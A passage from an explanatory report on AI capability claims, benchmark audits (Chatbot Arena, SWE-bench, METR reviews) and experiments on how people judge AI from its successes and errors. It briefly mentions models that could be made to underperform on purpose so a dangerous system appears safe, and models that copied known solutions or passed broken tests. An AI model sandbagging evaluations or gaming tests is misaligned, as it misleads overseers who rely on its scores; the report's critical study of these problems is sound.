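ARC Prize has been more consistent, but readers can misunderstand its position too. The Decoder reported that when ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between human and machine learning, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap necessary for AGI, but not sufficient. In its 2024 report on o3, ARC Prize had proposed a stricter sign, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It began planning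 its next benchmark after Astra's result, so it evidently expects to find more such tasks.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel is an experienced researcher, and a system that could do everything he can would meet many definitions of AGI.

### Proofs that few people can read

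The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that a breakdown can happen. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) says the run took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours.

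The first reports disagreed about the evidence. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) describes a press call and a dispute over credit with mathematicians who had published their own computer-checkable proofs. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports rumours about where the proof had come from, which OpenAI denied. A dispute over credit matters to the people involved and to anyone judging how independently the system worked, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

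The main problem mathematicians have found since then is that the Lean code does not prove the theorem in the way the paper does, as a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is probably correct, but the paper people would read to understand it lacks the computer check they thought it had. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication and then two years of general acceptance by mathematicians, so it will not give a formal verdict soon.

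Also on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including many of the Erdős solutions. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress because some may be wrong and the correct ones can differ enormously in importance. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London that month complained that AI companies were producing papers almost nobody could follow and keeping important details secret, which could create an illusion of progress.

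OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It published its model's work on two of them. One was about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, and the other was about a widely held assumption on how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third was a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five outside physicists assessed it.

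On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they published about a million lines of Lean code. OpenAI had still not released the written proof, which the committee said it did "not claim to fully understand".

The result covers only the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, the mass gap, requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the result a "very important milestone", but said that it built on work from the 1980s and that ten people like its author would have finished the job by the 1990s. He expects the mass gap to take much longer because there is no similar work to build on, so progress on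 the first half may be a poor guide to progress on the second.

Claims outside mathematics are harder to check, since no program can certify a discovery in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" could mean anything from having the central idea to analysing someone else's data. To judge Claude's part, an outsider would need to know what the Copenhagen group had already found and what it gave the model.

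### The sceptics and their critics

Marcus was right about the Erdős claim of October 2025, and about how readily people had believed it. His broader forecasts have a more mixed record. In November 2024 he declared that language models had reached diminishing returns, but OpenAI presented o3 the following month.

Marcus can answer that he meant the practice of training ever-larger models on more text. ARC Prize's 2024 report on o3 supports him there, arguing that more computing power could not have got GPT-4 to o3's score and that o3 succeeded by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. But readers who took Marcus to mean that AI progress was about to slow were badly misled, because companies changed methods and kept making progress.

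His complaint about reliability has held up better. OpenAI says that made-up answers fell from 12.2% with Sol to 4.2% with Astra on its internal tests. Artificial Analysis, using a different measure, found a fall from 92% to 51%. These are large improvements, but made-up answers are still a serious problem for anyone who needs correct ones.

Emily Bender and the former Google computer scientist Timnit Gebru object for a different reason. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two colleagues argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru added that engineers cannot test AGI for safety as they test other products, because nobody has specified what it is for. This second argument applies well to Brockman's and Huang's statements,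 which did not define AGI.

Critics such as Geoffrey Hinton reply, much as Agüera y Arcas does, that predicting text well takes understanding. The new proofs strengthen their case, because text can sound right without being right, but Lean rejects a proof if a single step fails. The proofs don't settle the philosophical question, since Bender and Gebru could still say that a program can produce a valid proof without knowing what its symbols mean. But they do show that if models lack this knowledge, it limits what they can accomplish less than many readers of the parrot paper supposed.

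Bender had also made a more specific claim, which soon proved wrong. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, to complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, could add two-digit numbers.

Low scores on ARC-AGI have misled people in a similar way:

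| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% in 2020; GPT-4o, 5% in 2024 | o3 preview, 75.7% or 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Released o3, under 3% in April 2025 | Leading models, above 90% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | All leading models, below 1% at launch | Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

ARC Prize designs each version around tasks that people find easy and current models fail. A low first score therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks, and is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. Later scores can also be a poor guide to this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's public competition reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, yet in March 2026 The Decoder was already calling the test effectively saturated, and gave much of the credit to better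 harnesses. ARC Prize had headed its April 2025 report on o3 "New ideas still needed". That may have been true, but anyone who took it to mean a wait of many years was wrong.

Sceptics can make their claims easier to judge by naming tasks and dates. Around the time of o3's announcement, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, that AI would not be able to do as many as eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and the recent Lean proofs suggest AI is close to doing this. Others were to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.

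## Audits of benchmarks and leaderboards

The disputes over o3 and Astra each concerned one company's results. Researchers have also audited whole benchmarks and leaderboards by repeating the tests, checking the questions or asking professionals to judge the answers. They have found several ways a published score can overstate a model's ability, and some ways it can understate it.

### The best of 27 variants

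On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, and nobody votes for a tie, its expected share of the votes is:

Share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to about 64% of the votes.

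LMArena lets companies test unreleased models anonymously and publishes ratings only for the models they release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, asked anonymous models who had made them and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and university laboratories tested none.

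Picking the best of many variants raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good. Each rating contains some random error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked, and the highest of 27 ratings will usually be one with a lucky error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the expected result is:

Expected best rating = true rating + c × standard error

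The standard error is the typical size of the random error, and c depends only on the number of variants. The last column of the table uses a standard error of roughly 11 points, which is implied by one model in the study whose margin of error was about 21 points either way.

| Variants tested | c | Expected excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
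| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A company that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score would report a rating about two standard errors too high. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of the votes, but many models have similar ratings, so it can raise a model several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Most of the team work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

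### LMArena's reply

LMArena answers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a gap of this size is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between the two results benefits from the noise. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

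The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, a number the researchers chose themselves. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same result if the standard error is about 5 points.

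LMArena adds that the excess disappears as new people vote. But a company can advertise its rank as soon as it has one, and few readers will check the rating again a month later. If a company tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena has promised to mark the rating as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

Luck alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 50 or 100 points, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them. LMArena considers that legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence works only if customers get the same model and want the same things from it as the voters did. Meta's Llama 4 entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. In the interview that Branford and Kraft quote, LeCun said the team had used different models for different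 benchmarks.

Developers can also train models specifically for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena conversations, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't measure human voters' preferences, because an AI model judges ArenaHard.

### Repeated attempts in older contests

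In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet, below Google's 4.82%. The organisers barred Baidu's team for a year after discovering that it had used about 30 accounts to submit answers more than 200 times in six months, though the rules allowed two submissions a week.

ImageNet's test set had 100,000 photographs, so the standard error of Baidu's score was about 0.07 percentage points. On average, the best of 200 equally good systems would beat its true error rate by 2.75 standard errors, or about 0.18 points, which is three quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. This calculation assumes that the systems' errors are independent, but similar networks tend to fail on the same photographs, so the real gain from picking the best score was probably smaller.

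Thousands of other researchers had kept to the rules but still tuned their systems to the same photographs for years. If this tuning had produced much of the apparent progress, the best systems should have done badly on new photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by collecting 10,000 new photographs by the same method ImageNet's makers had used. The systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed, and the best systems lost slightly less than the others. Researchers at MIT later attributed most of the drop to how Recht's team had selected the photographs, leaving less than four points unexplained.

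In another 2019 study, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found similar evidence in 120 contests on the website Kaggle. During a contest, Kaggle ranks contestants by their scores on one part of the hidden data, and it decides the winner by scores on another part. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little sign that contestants had tuned their systems too closely to the first part. The clearest exceptions were contests with very few test examples or with data that the organisers had not divided at random.

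These studies are good evidence that a benchmark can still rank systems correctly after years of honest competition. They are less reassuring about language models, whose developers train them on text from much of the internet. Kaggle contestants see a score after each attempt, but a language model's training data may include the answers.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers from MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance.

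The most detailed audits concern programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before the fix. It then writes a change to the code, which must pass all of a set of automated tests that the model doesn't have access to.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. One problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other problems have tests for fixes that aren't in the description.

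OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The Decoder mistakenly applied that percentage to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, where faults are most likely. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated, and there may be others among the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit.

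Faulty tests of this kind hold scores down. If nobody could solve those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, but this was weak evidence that AI progress was slowing, because few fair problems remained unsolved.

Contamination raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The tests for one of them required a setting that the description left out, and the model recalled it from later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. This proves that they had seen some of the material, but doesn't show how much it had raised their scores. OpenAI also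 had a possible motive for retiring the test, because contamination can make its rivals' models look better, as The Decoder notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and that engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

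The best score, 80.3%, is suspicious. A model with that score passed 587 problems, but by the lower count only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests accepted incomplete work, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all problems. A model might also have guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

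Some errors in these two benchmarks inflate scores and others lower them, and nobody knows how far they cancel out. A rise from 23% to 80% is too large for faulty problems alone to explain, unless models became much better at exploiting them. But a difference of two or three points between rival models could easily come from faulty problems.

### Whether a test fits its name

A benchmark can have secret, faultless questions and still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, conducted the review that Branford and Kraft cite, in which a little under half of 445 language-model benchmarks came with no evidence of validity. Twenty-nine specialists read the papers that introduced the benchmarks and recorded how each one defined, tested and scored an ability. Some of their other results were:

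- 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The 16% figure matters because, without an estimate of uncertainty, people reading a leaderboard can't tell whether the top model is better or scored highest by chance. The review covers academic conferences up to 2024, so newer tests and those published by companies may be better or worse. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

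Bean and colleagues give an example of how benchmarks that borrow questions from existing tests can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

The choice of questions can also create apparent progress. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose those five models and a sixth are equally capable, and each can answer its own random half of all possible questions. On the questions that the first five failed, they score 0% and the sixth scores 50%. In practice, questions that five models fail are usually hard for the sixth as well, so the effect is smaller.

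Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether the names of benchmarks correspond to different abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were also more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

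This could mean that capability benchmarks have misleading names, or that language models have something like a general ability that raises all their scores together. Such an ability would make it more reasonable to extrapolate from one test to another. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the rankings could agree even if models of the same size had quite different strengths. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a second capability score adds less evidence than one would expect from its different name.

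*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 papers criticising benchmarks, from computer science, sociology, philosophy and other fields. The researchers work for the European Commission's research centre, and the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which models pose systemic risks. The problems they describe include vague documentation, commercial pressure for record scores, and the possibility that developers could program models to do badly on purpose, which might make a dangerous system appear safe. The researchers searched for criticism by following citations from well-known critical papers, so their review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

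### From passing tests to finished work

Even a valid test of programming covers only part of a programmer's job. The maintainers of a public software project decide whether to merge proposed changes into its official code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by humans that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI code by 0.68 to allow for their strictness.

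After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others damaged other code or didn't solve the problem. METR's own staff had earlier reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks, and none of the changes that passed the tests was ready to merge.

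The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that they couldn't write acceptable code. It also found weak signs that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference became too uncertain to interpret when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

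METR also asked the maintainers about some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of these problems. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI had looked at the hardest problems, and with a sample of 27 the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools in their own work with similar programmers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But programmers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT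 Sloan. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total use did not increase.

The economists' explanation is that people still have to do the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking it. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. AI could therefore be as good at writing code as its test scores suggest and still have a much smaller effect on finished software.

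Other explanations are possible. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which would raise the number of commits even if no more code were written. Some of the extra code may be of little use, and new apps may need time to find users. Still, 30% more releases is a large gain for a technology that most programmers began using only a few years ago, and it could grow if AI takes over more of the checking. The gain is smaller than a forecast based on the 180% would have predicted, but larger than someone who dismissed test scores as pure hype would have expected.

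Other professions have a similar problem when they choose tools by their benchmark scores. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed nearly 239,000 college admissions essays and found that newer text analysis methods, which led the benchmarks, did not meaningfully outperform an older one.

### What hidden questions and outside testers can repair

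Keeping questions secret makes contamination less likely, and having outsiders run the tests stops a company from choosing the most flattering conditions. Wohnig and colleagues propose combining the two in something like a supervised exam. Each model would answer unseen questions in a sealed environment, because a company that runs its own model during a test can keep a copy of the questions. The organisers would regularly retire some questions and publish them for inspection.

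Neither an outside operator nor new questions from users would have prevented the best-of-27 problem, because Chatbot Arena already had both. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that it publish every variant's score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Readers could then see how many variants a company had tried and correct its best score for luck.

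Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tests because their problems and solutions were public. When a test is private, outsiders have to trust its owner to look for mistakes and admit them. Publishing retired questions lets outsiders check them, but only after people have used the scores.

Judging whether a model's work is good enough for an employer to use requires people who know the job, even when a benchmark has hidden questions and independent testing. Their judgements are slow and expensive to collect. When METR published its maintainers' verdicts in March 2026, the newest model in the study was more than five months old.

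## Experiments on how people generalise from an AI's successes

Even if every published score were accurate, people would still have to work out what else the system can do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested the hypothesis that people do this by "human projection", which means assuming that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for an AI. Mitchell criticised the same assumption. ChatGPT, for example, passed an MBA exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who projects would be too confident about its spelling after hearing about the exam, and too doubtful about its business knowledge after seeing the mistake.

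### Why hard successes impress people

Projection starts from a sensible way of judging people. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get 99% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils get 90% and 10%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the pupil is strong after a single answer:

| Question | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
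|---|---|---|
| Easy | 52% | 9% |
| Hard | 86% | 31% |

A right answer to a hard question is impressive, and a wrong answer to an easy one is damning. But if an AI gets easy and hard questions right equally often, the difficulty of the question makes no difference to what its answer reveals. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake with a formula:

Perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

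Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success was unrelated to how difficult people found the problems, as it failed roughly a fifth of them at every level.

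The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on some of the problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. The second group predicted on average that ChatGPT would solve 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and only 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, confidence in ChatGPT was about 3 points lower, while confidence in another person fell about twice as fast.

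In the next part, 809 participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their prediction of whether it would solve another. The researchers estimated that success on a typical problem that people find hard raised participants' confidence about 13 points more than success on a typical easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered their confidence about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

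Similarity between problems may explain part of this result, a possibility that Dreyfuss and Raux consider. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so they may have thought success on another hard problem was relevant because the two were similar. But similarity can't explain why failures on easy problems lowered expectations more, or why people expected ChatGPT to struggle with hard problems before they had seen any of its answers.

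Dreyfuss and Raux do not say that projection is irrational. For someone who knows little about AI, experience with people may be the best guide available. ChatGPT 3.5 is more than three years old, and newer models may fail at different tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people reason about AI than of how wrong they are about today's systems.

### Handing over too much

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection affects decisions. Participants gave each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten final problems of each kind. These are the average results to expect from each choice:

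| Choice | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems only | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems only | 8.9 |

Some participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and produced its answers as if typing them. The others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box", with no name or other human features. Of the 59 people with Morgan, 34% used AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group.

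The groups were small, so the 34% and 15% are about 20 people and 9 people. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be from about 4 to 35 percentage points. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but this accounted for only part of the difference. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those with the black box also used AI for everything less often, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think participants in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the later sample which problems came from grade school and which came from high school.

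Using AI for everything lowered the score by only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use it lowered the score by 4.3. Excessive trust was the smaller mistake in this experiment, though it would be worse in a job where errors on easy tasks are dangerous.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, projection can lead a company to use AI too little at first and too much later. The company initially rejects an AI that is better than its staff at only some tasks. Once the AI has improved enough, the company uses it for everything, including work its staff still do better. The experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to test this.

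### Strange mistakes

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, answers parents' questions by choosing from a collection of human-checked answers. It sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. For 451 parents, the useless answers were mistakes a person might plausibly make, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other 454 saw stranger mistakes, such as a reply about baby food brands. Separate groups of parents had judged the two kinds of answer equally useless.

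Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more after strange mistakes than after plausible ones. When parents were offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen plausible mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the choice of link is much stronger evidence than later use.

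Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as useful, so those who gave up on it after a strange mistake probably missed out on useful advice. Strange mistakes may even be safer than less obvious ones. Any parent would notice an off-topic reply about baby food, but one who skims an answer about installing a car seat might believe it had answered their question even if it hadn't.

A more recent experiment found no clear effect of this kind on behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

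More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers expected. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But they averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment doesn't rule out a real effect of 3 cents, which is about how much two additional errors lowered bids. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. Projection may therefore have affected participants' stated views of AI more than their bids.

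Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can see what the weaknesses are. The diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so participants could easily notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. Dewey's users had no similar pattern to learn. If this explanation is right, a company could prevent some of the distrust by telling customers where its system fails. The researchers have not tested the explanation yet, but they propose an experiment that varies how easy the pattern is to learn.

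### Predicting people and predicting machines

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine, logic and moral philosophy. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

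For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is evidence against the idea that any success makes people think AI can do everything. To get enough data on the exceptions, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and asked about those more often.

People's inferences within a subject looked reasonable but were sometimes wrong. One question described players swapping positions in a football match and asked where one of them ended up. After seeing a model answer it correctly, people became more confident that the model would also get an almost identical question right. Meta's Llama 2 answered only the first correctly. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

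In a small side study, Vafa and colleagues compared how well participants predicted people's and language models' answers to chemistry and logic questions. The study used 585 pairs of questions and 15 human test-takers, and participants didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. They predicted people's answers better than models' answers. Their confident predictions about people were usually more accurate than their uncertain ones, but confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy when they were predicting models' answers.

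Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, found a similar difference in a computer game where the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They showed 119 students the first part of each landing and asked whether it would succeed. When the students knew whether a human or an AI was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the human pilots' successes and 66% of their failures, but only 62% and 54% of the AI's. They did about as badly with the AI when they didn't know who was flying, so the cause was probably its flying style and not their attitude to machines. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them. The students thought they had predicted both kinds of pilot equally well.

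Vafa and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose model A can do arithmetic but no other mathematics. Model B can also do advanced calculus, but not ordinary calculus. After trying both, a user might give A only arithmetic but trust B with all three subjects. If the user asks B about each subject equally often, B fails a third of the time, while A never fails. But B also gives correct answers in advanced calculus, which A can't do, so a lower success rate doesn't always make a model less valuable.

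Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them with people's expectations, which they estimated with BERT. GPT-4 matched expectations best when trusting a wrong answer counted as equally bad as doubting a right one. It was still the best when trusting a wrong answer counted as nine times as bad, and came last only when that mistake counted as 99 times as bad.

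That last comparison is weak evidence that larger models are harder to predict. The eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies that people's average confidence in answers that turned out wrong was a little over 60% for every model, and only slightly higher for GPT-4. Some difference is natural, because people have good reason to trust a model that is usually right, even on the occasions when it is wrong. The score also barely reflects GPT-4's lower error rate, which matters a great deal to anyone who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

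### Carrying expectations from one task to another

People who use the same system repeatedly may generalise more widely than people who see a single answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use an AI for ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control how accurate it was at each task. After every round participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

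Participants carried some of their confidence in the AI over to the next task. Those who finished one task with 10 points more confidence began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to reset their beliefs for each task. This seems too strict, because success at one task can be some evidence about another. The language models that Desai and colleagues tested, for example, often ranked similarly on benchmarks with quite different names. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, however, the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, and participants had no way of knowing that.

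Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends. The researchers' version of the rule treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations:

New estimate = (S × starting estimate + right answers) ÷ (S + right answers + wrong answers)

S is the number of imaginary earlier observations. If S is 10 and the starting estimate is 60%, one right answer should raise the estimate to 64%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 55%. Someone who changed their estimate by half as much would say 62% or 57%.

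The same researchers later reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67% of the estimates did not change after a round. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule recommends. The 95% figure does not show that the people who changed their estimates reasoned almost perfectly, because it excludes every estimate that stayed the same. People whose estimates stayed the same may still have learned something. For example, someone who answers in round numbers may say 60% before and after a right answer, even if they have become slightly more confident.

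When people revise their expectations slowly, one impressive result is less likely to transform what they expect. But hype may also last longer, because people who start with inflated expectations could need to see many failures before they lower them.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

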